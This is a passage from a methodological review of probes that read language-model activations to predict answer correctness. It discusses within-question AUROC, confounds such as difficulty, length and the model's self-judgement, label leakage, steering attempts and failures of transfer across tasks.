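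Changing length directly can help separate these possibilities. Braun and colleagues padded reasoning traces with irrelevant counting while keeping the answer fixed, to see how sensitive uncertainty scores are to length. The same test would work for an outcome-labelled direction. If padding lowers the score of an otherwise identical response, the direction is sensitive to extra text, even when that text contains no reasoning. If padding has no effect but regressing out length still weakens the direction, what regression removed may represent something that usually accompanies long responses, such as repeated checking or the difficulty of the question.

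## Correct and incorrect answers to the same question

To compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question, a researcher has the model answer each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and keeps the questions that have at least one of each.

Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question holds difficulty, topic and prompt fixed. The answers can still differ in anything that arises during generation, including length, style, confidence and how early the final answer appears. They can also differ in how the model judges them. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* separates this judgement from correctness.

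The usual measure is the *within-question AUROC*, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect answer to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar measure, because a score that only separates easy questions from hard ones doesn't help choose between two answers to one question.

Sampling several answers to each question makes little difference if the researcher then pools answers across questions. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions many times each. In the pooled answers, an average of 99% of correct-incorrect pairs came from different questions. Their best confidence score measures how far the most probable token is ahead of the twentieth, averaged over the response. Its AUROC was 0.801 for pairs from different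 questions and 0.583 for pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, so a researcher who saw only that figure would have almost no sign of the weaker same-question result.

### Which questions qualify

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, n answers contain n(n − 1)p(1 − p) correct-incorrect pairs on average. With four answers, that is 3 pairs for a question the model gets right half the time, about 1.1 at 90% and 0.24 at 98%. Questions of medium difficulty therefore dominate any average over pairs. Giving every question equal weight reduces this imbalance, but questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong still contribute no pairs.

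A model that sometimes solves a problem probably fails on it because of a slip or an unlucky choice of approach. If it never solves the problem, it may lack the necessary knowledge. A direction learned only from questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong may therefore not detect failures caused by missing knowledge.

Questions that a model answers both correctly and incorrectly can be scarce. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers from Qwen3-14B to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and only 266 questions had both correct and incorrect answers. Requiring several answers of each kind gives steadier estimates but excludes more hard questions. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sampled 200 answers to each of 71 prompts in its hardest group. Requiring at least four correct and four incorrect answers left 55 prompts,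 and requiring at least 11 of each left 28.

Keeping only mixed questions, which the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly, removes difficulty as a confound only if answers are compared within each question. Zhou and colleagues measured how often, of two questions, the one with the higher success rate also had the higher average confidence. The figure was 0.740 for all questions and 0.666 for mixed ones, because mixed questions can still differ in difficulty: the model may solve one 90% of the time and another 10% of the time.

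### How much of the signal remains

Bulut reconstructed a probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of reasoning, described in Joey David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), using 256 answers by a small DeepSeek-R1 model to each of 128 mathematics problems. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 when answers were pooled across problems. When correct and incorrect answers were compared within each problem, for the 22 problems with enough of both, the AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). It stayed close to chance at nine later points up to token 512.

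A probe trained on pooled answers may have learned difficulty and missed a weaker signal within problems. Bulut checked this by subtracting each problem's average activation before training, which removes anything constant within a problem. The new probe scored 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 and 0.52 to 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem worked well from the start on only three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, length was still a confound, because the model had given the failed answers without reasoning and they were four to six times shorter than the correct ones.

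Probes that read activations later do better. Xi and colleagues read activations at the last token before the answer, when the reasoning is complete. The table compares their results for Qwen3-14B with those of the two studies above.

| Study | Score | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | Probe after four tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Xi and colleagues | Probe before the answer, TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 |
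| Xi and colleagues | Same, EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 |
| Xi and colleagues | Same, NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 |
| Xi and colleagues | Same, SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Token confidence, whole response | 0.799 | 0.583 |

Xi and colleagues' probe separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question better than chance on all four datasets. But counting how often each answer appears among the ten samples works about as well. Over all four datasets, the probe scored 0.650 and answer frequency 0.637 for Qwen3-14B, and 0.637 and 0.669 for Ministral-3-8B. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score was also about as accurate as taking a majority vote. The probe may therefore be detecting how strongly the model favours an answer, which is closer to confidence than to correctness.

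*A Heckler in the Hidden State* gives another reason to suspect that confidence is the confound. On coding problems with both correct and incorrect answers, its probe scored 0.842 for the model DiffuCoder, and a measure of token confidence scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, token confidence scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.703 against 0.677.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 50 problems and read the last token of each complete answer. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong answers. In three of four models, the average error score was 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but in Qwen2.5-14B it was only 0.13 higher. In a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model with 14 such problems, the difference was −0.30, which could easily be chance (p = 0.447).

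### Leaks and wrong labels

A within-question signal can exist without representing correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, by Jan Kirin, examines one such signal in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that is *looped*, meaning it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. In the main task, Horizon Logic, the model had to use facts and if-then rules to work out whether a statement was true, false or impossible to determine. Kirin sampled four answers to each question.

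At first, Kirin cut each response at the line reading "FINAL ANSWER" and trained a probe on the activations before it. Over 680 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.652 for surface features such as length. But in an audit of 1,557 answers with a readable final choice, 871 (56%) stated the correct conclusion before that line. The probe could have been detecting whether a stated answer was correct instead of predicting whether a future one would be. This is a form of *leakage*, in which the set-up gives a classifier information it isn't supposed to have.

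On GSM8K, Kirin had tried to prevent this by also cutting the text where the reference answer first appeared. But the cut created another leak, because where the text ended now depended on the label the probe had to predict. A correct response usually contains the reference number, so its text stopped just before the answer, while an incorrect response could run on to the final-answer line.

Many of the GSM8K labels were also wrong. The original test limited the model to 224 tokens. When Kirin applied that limit to 600 other problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers with a readable number were correct. The original procedure would have marked 747 of the 2,400 new answers wrong even though they were right. A direction learned from such labels would partly separate short solutions from long ones.

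Related examples can also leak information when they are split between the training and test data. This happened in an earlier version of Kirin's *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), in which a probe predicts which of two replies a person preferred. Each pair of replies gave two examples, the difference between their activations and the same difference with its sign reversed. The probe had no constant term, so if it classified one example correctly, it always classified the other correctly too. A random split often put one in the training data and the other in the test data, and the reported accuracy was 84.5%. Accuracy was 61.5% when both were kept on the same side of the split.

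A second probe scored each reply separately and was right 21.75% of the time, far below chance. Often, a test reply's partner was in the training data, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe had learned features of the conversation, so it tended to give the test reply its partner's label. When the split kept partners together, its accuracy was 54.9%. Answers to the same question share just as much context, so they all have to go in either the training set or the test set.

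The order of the replies can also distort pairwise comparisons. A larger classifier in the same study was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply always came first, and 19.2% when it always came second. It had mostly learned to favour the first reply. Averaging its scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

### The first 48 tokens

Kirin then tested the probe's predictions before the model had stated an answer. On 599 new logic questions, the probe used only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each response. Kirin chose this cutoff without looking at the labels. It was the longest at which at least three-quarters of the training responses did not yet contain an answer. Kirin excluded responses that already contained one by that point.

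On 412 answers to questions outside the training data, 45 of them wrong, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, much higher than the 0.515 for the model's token confidence over the same 48 tokens. However, prompt length and the number of proof steps together scored 0.686, which suggested that much of the probe's signal reflected question difficulty.

A second set of 1,164 harder questions tested this with an analysis fixed in advance. The baseline now combined token confidence with six features of the question, including the number of proof steps and which option was correct. The baseline scored 0.681 and the activations 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excluded zero depended on how the software divided the questions for cross-validation, and it did in 16 of 31 equally valid divisions.

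The baseline had to include the correct option because the activations already indicate it. On the first set, Kirin trained another probe to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 answers that turned out wrong, this probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's actual choice 17.4%. When two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each answer's own option only 54% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. So after 48 tokens, the activations contain information about the problem's solution but little about which option that particular response will choose.

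Even so, the correctness probe distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, which question difficulty can't explain. On the second set, it scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs from questions outside the training data (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. When Kirin used cross-validation to score all 237 available pairs, the probe was right on 71%. The first set gave a similar result, 68% of 209 pairs.

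### Early answers that turn out wrong

The timing of the final answer explains much of the within-question result. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the model stated its final answer later in the correct response than in the incorrect one. The probe was right on 76% of the 185 pairs in which the incorrect response gave its answer earlier, but on only 52% of the other 52 pairs. Nearly all the answers came after the 48 opening tokens that the probe used, so it wasn't detecting the answers. It seems to have detected something in the opening that correlates with answering early, perhaps a sign that the model is about to skip some of the reasoning.

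If the direction represented correctness, it should also work when the correct answer comes first. The result on those 52 pairs is some evidence that it doesn't, but with so few pairs, a true rate of 60% is still plausible. Kirin also ran the timing checks after seeing the main result.

The same information is in the text. A simple classifier was right on 75% of the 73 pairs using counts of words and short character sequences in the prompt and the same 48 tokens. On all 237 pairs, it was right on 76% and the probe on 71%. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned for this task, also matched the probe.

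Activations depend only on the prompt and the tokens so far, so a good enough text classifier could always match a probe. The success of such a simple classifier is more informative, because it means that the wording of the opening contains the signal. The probe may still make its prediction in a different way, but these results can be explained without assuming that the activations represent anything deeper than the style of the opening.

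Little evidence remains for a signal found only in the activations. Across questions in the second set, adding the activations improved on a baseline of the simple text classifier and the question features by 0.014, with an interval that includes zero (−0.023 to 0.050). On the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa within questions by 0.096 when Kirin scored every answer by cross-validation. But on the 57 pairs that neither had trained on, DeBERTa scored 0.754 and the probe 0.719, a difference that chance could easily explain.

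It is also unclear whether the within-question signal exists outside the logic task. Ouro-RLTT was right so often on GSM8K that only 93 of 2,000 problems gave usable pairs. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, with an interval from 45% to 61%. This is compatible with no signal, but also with a signal about half as far above chance as on the logic task. If the probe mainly detects early answers, that would explain a weaker result on GSM8K, where right and wrong answers hardly differed in timing. The result for a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, on the logic questions was also inconclusive, at 57% of 102 pairs.

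### Attempts to use the signal

A signal that separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question should help to choose among finished answers. Kirin tested this with a probe that reads complete answers, using 39 logic questions that each had both correct and incorrect answers. The probe picked a correct answer for 34 of them, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only length and format picked a correct answer for 35, largely by avoiding responses that never gave a readable answer.

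Kirin also tried to make the model produce better answers by steering, and chose the direction in seven ways:

- the weight vector of a probe
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers
- a rescaled version of the probe's direction
- the gradient of a probe's score, which gives the change in activations that raises the score fastest
- three small trained networks that supply the vector to add: one derived from a classifier, one trained to raise the probability of the correct answer, and one trained by reinforcement learning to earn a reward for success

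None of the learned directions consistently raised the success rate on new questions. The probe's weight vector and the mean difference were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.10. The network trained by reinforcement learning earned more reward during training, but on 12 new tasks with four answers each, its success rate was 47.9%, compared with 45.8% for a random direction of the same size and 43.8% without steering. The learned direction therefore produced one more correct answer than the random one.

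These tests are weak because Kirin tried the first three directions on only six tasks each, and the pushes were small. The directions also came from older probes, not the one that reads the first 48 tokens, so the results don't show whether steering along that probe's direction would work.

Other interventions did no better. Kirin copied the model's state partway through its computation, perturbed the copies and let each continue. On four tasks, this found a correct answer in 61% of cases, compared with 75% for the same number of ordinary samples. Giving extra loops to questions that a probe marked as hard worked no better than assigning them at random. Kirin also fine-tuned the model to give correct answers when a fixed direction was added and incorrect ones when it was subtracted. Adding the direction changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points (interval −3.6 to 5.0), and the fine-tuning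 itself lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

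## Cases where the model's judgement and the truth disagree

Two answers to the same question can match in topic, difficulty and length but differ in whether the model would judge them correct if asked. This self-judgement is hard to separate from correctness because a reasonably accurate model mostly endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. If a model endorses 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, a score that represents only the model's judgement would have an AUROC of 0.90 for correctness.

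The two explanations make opposite predictions only when a right answer that the model rejects is compared with a wrong answer that it endorses. In this example, these comparisons make up 1% of all right-wrong pairs, so a direction could rank all of them wrongly and still have an AUROC of 0.99. Collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't help. A researcher has to find these conflicts and test the direction on them separately, much as *Masked by Consensus* tested probes on questions where two models disagree.

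### A two-by-two design

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), Yi-Long Lu ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The questions were 5,549 mathematics problems with numerical answers and 17,856 questions about which actor played a given character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times, with some randomness. Lu kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers, and randomly picked one right and one wrong answer to each.

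The model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" in the separate judgement turn determined the self-judgement. A pair stayed in the main analysis only if the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. Crossing correctness with self-judgement gives four cells:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

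For example, if a model answers 197 to 14 × 14 and then endorses that answer, the case belongs in cell C (wrong but endorsed). A direction that represents correctness should rank answers in cell B (right but rejected) above those in cell C, and a direction that represents the model's self-judgement should do the reverse.

The models endorsed their answers at very different rates. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its answers in the mathematics sample, including 1,719 wrong ones, and rejected only 168 right ones. Llama endorsed 22% of its answers in the film sample, including 293 wrong ones, and rejected 1,853 right ones.

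The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the request for a judgement, but they can still contain information that the model later uses to judge the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) supports this possibility with evidence that models retrieve their verbal confidence from a stored state instead of computing it only when asked.

### Splitting the usual contrast

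The algebra for confounds extends easily to this design. Let o be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be 1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Then

h = b + o·c + s·j + o·s·x + ε

where c is the vector for correctness, j is the vector for self-judgement, and x covers any effect of their combination. If ε averages zero in every cell, the cell averages are

μ_A = b + c + j + x
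μ_B = b + c − j − x
μ_C = b − c + j − x
μ_D = b − c − j + x

When judgement and truth usually agree, most right answers are in A and most wrong ones in D, so the usual contrast is close to

μ_A − μ_D = 2c + 2j

This mixes the two properties in full. With all four cells, a researcher can compare right and wrong answers that received the same judgement, and endorsed and rejected answers that are equally correct:

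W_correct = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] = 2c

W_judge = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] = 2j

These two directions add up to the usual contrast, and the combination term cancels from both.

The same model predicts how the usual contrast will rank the conflicts. The average wrong but endorsed answer differs from the average right but rejected one by μ_C − μ_B = 2j − 2c, so the difference in their scores is

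(2c + 2j) · (2j − 2c) = 4(‖j‖² − ‖c‖²)

The wrong answers therefore score higher on average whenever self-judgement shifts activations further than correctness does, whatever the angle between c and j.

Suppose that c is (1, 0), j is (0, 2), and b and x are zero. Right answers that the model endorses then score 10 along the usual contrast, (2, 4), and wrong answers that it rejects score −10. Wrong answers that it endorses score 6, and right answers that it rejects score −6. The direction therefore separates right from wrong answers perfectly when the model's judgement agrees with the truth, but misclassifies every answer when they disagree.

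Training a new direction on the conflicts alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the model rejected every right answer among them. A direction for correctness and a reversed direction for self-judgement would therefore fit the data equally well.

### Results on the conflicts

Lu learned each direction in one domain and tested it on the conflicts in the other, averaging the AUROC over layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Lu also tested an ordinary mean-difference direction, computed from correctness labels alone.

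| Model | Learned on → tested on | Ordinary mean difference: ranks wrong but endorsed higher | Self-judgement direction: predicts self-judgement | Correctness direction: predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → film | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Film → mathematics | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → film | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Film → mathematics | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
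| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → film | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Film → mathematics | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → film | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Film → mathematics | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight tests, the ordinary mean difference tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it did not, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 and every 95% interval above 0.5. This direction averages the differences between one right and one wrong answer to each question, so question difficulty cancels out. The model's judgement of its own answers does not cancel out, because the models endorsed right answers more often than wrong ones, by 10 to 51 percentage points according to the published counts.

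The self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement in every test, with scores of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored only 0.167 to 0.441 at predicting correctness, and seven of the eight intervals lay entirely below 0.5. Lu reused these directions on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and found the same pattern. In all 16 of these tests, the self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 and the correctness direction scored below it.

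### What below chance means

An AUROC of 0.222 means that the correctness direction carries information about the answers but usually ranks incorrect answers above correct ones. In the conflict cases, correctness and self-judgement are exact opposites, so an AUROC of 0.222 for predicting correctness is also an AUROC of 0.778 for predicting self-judgement.

Lu also used all four cells to estimate how much correctness and self-judgement each change the score when the question stays the same. For Llama's direction from mathematics to film, a right answer still scored about 0.42 standard deviations higher than a wrong one with the same judgement. But an answer the model endorsed scored about 1.11 higher than one it rejected that was equally right or wrong. By these estimates, a wrong answer the model endorses scores about 0.69 higher than a right answer it rejects. In all eight tests, the direction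 built to represent correctness depended more on self-judgement than on correctness.

The algebra shows what this requires. Within one domain, the correctness direction ranks right but rejected answers above wrong but endorsed ones by

2c · (2c − 2j) = 4(‖c‖² − c · j)

This is negative only if c points partly along j and the self-judgement shift is large enough. The split has therefore not produced two independent directions. The same happens across domains if the correctness direction from one domain lines up better with self-judgement in the other than with correctness there.

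The overlap may arise because a yes-or-no label doesn't record how strongly the model endorses an answer. If the model endorses its right answers more strongly than its wrong ones, right and wrong answers within the endorsed group still differ in judgement, and that difference becomes part of the "correctness" direction. In that case, even the 0.42 might not reflect correctness.

### Length, likelihood and shuffled labels

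To test other explanations, Lu subtracted the correctness direction's AUROC from the self-judgement direction's. The difference ranged from 0.138 to 0.761 across the eight main tests.

Length was a plausible confound, because the two kinds of conflict in Llama's mathematics answers were 1.2 standard deviations apart in length. After matching on the combined length of question and answer, the difference was still 0.198 to 0.772, although matching discarded 19% to 82% of the conflicts. Regressing out the response's length and the average log-probability of its tokens left a difference of 0.180 to 0.751. Every interval in both analyses excluded zero, so neither length nor token probability explains the pattern.

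Lu also shuffled the correctness and self-judgement labels 100 times and recomputed the directions. The shuffled differences averaged about zero, and the real difference was above their 95% range in every test. The result therefore depends on the real labels, not just on the choice of test cases.

### How far the result extends

The sample is highly selected. OLMo gave both a usable right answer and a usable wrong answer to 1,584 of the 5,549 mathematics questions, and only 362 of those pairs passed the confidence filter. Lu therefore repeated the analysis with other cut-offs, including one that kept every judged answer. The pattern was weaker without the filter but still present, with a positive difference in 228 of 280 combinations of layer and test, compared with 252 at the original cut-off.

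The study doesn't estimate how common conflicts are in ordinary use, where many questions produce only right or only wrong answers. If conflicts are rare, a direction that misclassifies them could still be a useful predictor.

Grading errors tend to fall among the cases where the model's judgement and the grade disagree. If a model judges well, some of the answers it endorses but the grader marks wrong may be right. Lu removed every film question with more than one actor in the reference data, and the difference changed by no more than 0.030. An unusual spelling of an actor's name could still cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

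But grading errors would have to be implausibly common to explain the result. If the ordinary mean difference represented only correctness, errors could bring Llama's AUROC on film to 0.794 only if the error rates in the two conflict groups averaged at least 79%. Even if every endorsed answer marked wrong were actually right, 59% of the rejected answers marked right would have to be wrong, which is about 1,090 of the 2,780 film answers marked correct.

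It is less clear what self-judgement measures. A model could answer "Yes" because it is confident, because it is inclined to agree, or because it is committed to an answer it has already given. To check whether the wording mattered, Lu collected new judgements on MMLU and TruthfulQA using the letters X and Y, and averaged over both assignments of the letters. The difference was positive in all 16 tests, ranging from 0.176 to 0.682. Four intervals included zero, all in sets with only 4 or 13 correct answers that the model had rejected. These results make a simple preference for the word "Yes" unlikely, but Lu acknowledges that they don't distinguish endorsement or commitment from an assessment of correctness. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives some support to the commitment explanation, because in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B the output of a fixed probe moved with the answer that the model kept.

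In one combination of model and domain, the correctness direction did predict correctness. When Lu learned directions on some mathematics questions and tested them on others, Llama's correctness direction predicted correctness at 0.693, and its self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement at 0.652. Llama's activations may therefore contain a correctness signal for mathematics that is separate from self-judgement. In the other seven combinations, the correctness direction scored 0.219 to 0.483. Llama's mathematics correctness direction also failed on film questions, where it scored 0.222.

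Lu didn't steer along any of these directions, so the study can't show whether the models use them when they answer or judge. Lu also tested only directions built from averages. A trained probe might separate correctness from self-judgement better.

### Probes and features that come apart

Two studies of trained probes seem to contradict this overlap. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) trained one probe to predict whether an answer was right and another to predict whether the model would later commit to an answer or abstain. The cosine between the two probes' weight vectors was −0.01. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a cosine below 0.04 between the probes for accuracy and for stated confidence in Qwen-2.5-7B-Base.

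These findings are compatible with the overlap. A probe's weights are fitted to extract a signal from the activations and need not match the direction in which the class means differ, so two probes can have perpendicular weights even when the corresponding mean differences point in similar directions.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used another two-by-two design to look for separate signals of uncertainty and correctness. They measured uncertainty on MMLU questions by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answer letters, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several letters. They labelled the lowest-entropy quarter of questions "confident" and the highest-entropy quarter "uncertain", and dropped the rest.

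They then used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B into features. Features counted as uncertainty features if they were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers, and as incorrectness features if they were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers. In Llama, 700 features met only the uncertainty test, 255 only the incorrectness test, and 102 both.

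The features linked only to incorrectness predicted correctness barely better than chance. Three of the features linked to both incorrectness and uncertainty, all from one layer, had an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for output entropy alone. In this experiment, the features that best predicted correctness also tracked uncertainty.

Suppressing the incorrectness features one at a time lowered Llama's accuracy by an average of only 0.03 percentage points. Suppressing 55 of the features linked to both properties raised accuracy only from 61.9% to 63.0% but cut entropy by 75%, making the model far more confident. Patel and colleagues chose these 55 partly because suppressing them individually did not lower accuracy on other questions. Suppressing random features chosen in the same way had almost no effect.

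Patel and colleagues have only weak evidence for a separate set of incorrectness features, although they conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. When they divided the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their classification, and most of the others were linked to uncertainty too. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may have passed by chance. That would help explain why these features predict so little and why suppressing them has no effect.

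*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) provides better evidence that activations can add information to the model's own verdict. The researchers gave true and false claims to 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they selected the half of the claims on which the model's yes-or-no verdict was most confident. On those claims, they compared how well the verdict and a direction learned from truth labels separated true claims from false ones.

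On TruthfulQA, where the confident verdicts were wrong 39% of the time, the direction had the higher AUROC for every model. The median advantage was 0.18 for a mean difference and 0.30 for logistic regression. A direction that represented only the verdict shouldn't have this advantage. On three other datasets, the median advantage was between 0.008 and 0.116.

However, the directions were learned from labelled claims in the same dataset, while the verdicts came from models with no such training. Part of the advantage could come from regularities in how TruthfulQA's false answers are written. The advantage was also small for the largest model, Llama-405B, at 0.03 and 0.06. Gorbett and colleagues used supplied claims, so their result doesn't show that the directions would have the same advantage on a model's own answers.

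### Wrong answers that draw on real associations

A model may treat a wrong answer as correct because it has recalled something real about the subject. Cheang and colleagues found these association-driven errors hard to detect. Their best detector for Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token, had an AUROC of 0.69 on these errors and 0.93 on others. The probe's training data included association-driven errors, so a lack of relevant examples doesn't explain the poor result. Token probability had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.86 on the same two groups.

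The activations help explain the difficulty. At layer 25, correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another, and so did association-driven errors. Other errors were more similar to one another, averaging about 0.5. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how much information the model retrieves about the subject. A well-known subject moves the activation in a direction specific to that subject, whether the answer is right or wrong, while an obscure one leaves it close to a common starting point.

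Training Llama to refuse produced a similar pattern. After training on 1,000 errors that did not involve a strong association, along with correct answers it was meant to keep giving, the model refused 82% of new prompts that led to the same kind of error. It refused 28% of the prompts that had led to association-driven errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among prompts it had answered correctly. Training directly on association-driven errors raised the refusal rate for such prompts to only 33%.

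Recall could explain why Lu's directions rank wrong film answers so highly when the model endorses them, since a model that retrieves a strong association may also tend to endorse it. But Cheang and colleagues didn't ask their models to judge the answers, so it is unknown how often models endorse association-driven errors. Recall of facts about a subject is also unlikely to explain a direction that transfers between film questions and multi-step mathematics. A broader property, such as how familiar or fluent an answer is, would fit both domains better.

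### Familiar wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the separation of true from false statements depends on familiar wording. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher for text the model predicts less well. For each change, they trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance couldn't come from applying a probe trained on the original statements to altered ones.

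For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on simple original statements had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Probe performance fell as the statements became less predictable, and also fell in other models and datasets. The model's true-or-false judgements worsened faster than the probes did. Familiar wording therefore seems to support both the signal in the activations and the model's judgement, which could be one reason the two are hard to separate.

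The probes may also have done worse because the model couldn't understand the altered text, since typos make a statement harder to read as well as less familiar. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without making the statements measurably less predictable, so perplexity doesn't capture everything that affects the probes' performance.

Negation was an exception. The non-linear probe separated true statements from false ones as well as before, even though adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth. Haller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the representation is robust to negation. However, they had trained a new probe on the negated statements, and it could have learned the opposite rule, that a familiar association combined with "not" is false.

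## Transfer to other tasks

If a direction learned from mathematics answers also separates right from wrong answers about films, it can't depend only on quirks of the mathematics problems. Researchers often conclude that the direction represents something general, such as correctness.

Transfer to other tasks doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended behaviour, because a confound can be general too. Models do better on easy questions in nearly every task, so a direction for easiness should transfer widely. A failure to transfer isn't decisive either, because a model may represent the same property along different directions in different tasks.

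The algebra for mean differences covers both cases. Let v_S be the mean difference in the source task, where the researcher learns the direction, and v_T the mean difference in the target task. Along v_S, the average success and the average failure in the target task are separated by

v_S · v_T / ‖v_S‖

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) illustrates transfer with coloured shapes. A direction that separates red squares from red circles works on blue shapes to the extent that the difference between the mean activations for squares and circles points the same way in both colours. It fails if the two differences are perpendicular, and it ranks the blue shapes backwards if the cosine between them is negative.

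In the worked example of easy questions and checked work, the mean difference points almost entirely along easiness. Suppose a researcher names this direction "checking" and applies it to a new task where the model succeeds on 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, whether or not it checks its work. The direction still has an AUROC of 0.85. The researcher might take this as confirmation of the name, although checking has no effect on success in the new task.

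### Where transfer fails

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic-regression probes on a model's own answers to seven sets of questions, which another language model graded. In the main experiment, they read Qwen2.5-7B's last layer at the token that ends the answer. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between these and the sets of biology or arithmetic questions. The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from the question alone also transferred between factual sets but failed on mathematical word problems.

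Training on more tasks didn't fix the poor transfer. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. Even the best weighted combination of the other six tasks' probes, fitted with labels from the seventh task, did worse than the seventh task's own probe. A more flexible classifier with 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe given the same training tasks.

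Azizian and colleagues also found that activations from different tasks form separate clusters, and suggested that this explains the failures to transfer. But a constant shift in activations between tasks can't cause those failures by itself. It adds the same amount to every score in the new task, which leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. For transfer to fail, the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers has to change.

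*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) reports a similar failure for Gemma-3 probes that predict errors before the model answers. Probes trained on medical questions had an average AUROC of 0.50 on questions whose answers appear in a supplied passage, and probes trained on passage-based questions averaged 0.49 on medical ones. Probes trained and tested on passage-based questions scored 0.76 to 0.81, compared with 0.52 for prompt length and 0.54 for word frequencies. A direction can therefore beat simple surface baselines and still be specific to one kind of task. Transfer scores on individual test sets ranged widely, from 0.36 to 0.74, although the highest came from a set with only eight errors.

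A probe can score lower on a new task even if the representation hasn't changed. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies and probed them for a quantity they needed to compute. On a different mix of studies, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the new data contained less information about the quantity, so the best possible score fell from 0.82 to 0.47. In both cases, the probe recovered about four-fifths of the available improvement over a simple baseline. For directions learned from outcome labels, a researcher can roughly check for this by training a new probe on the target task. If the new probe also does badly, the original direction's low score is only weak evidence against it.

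### The same direction at different layers

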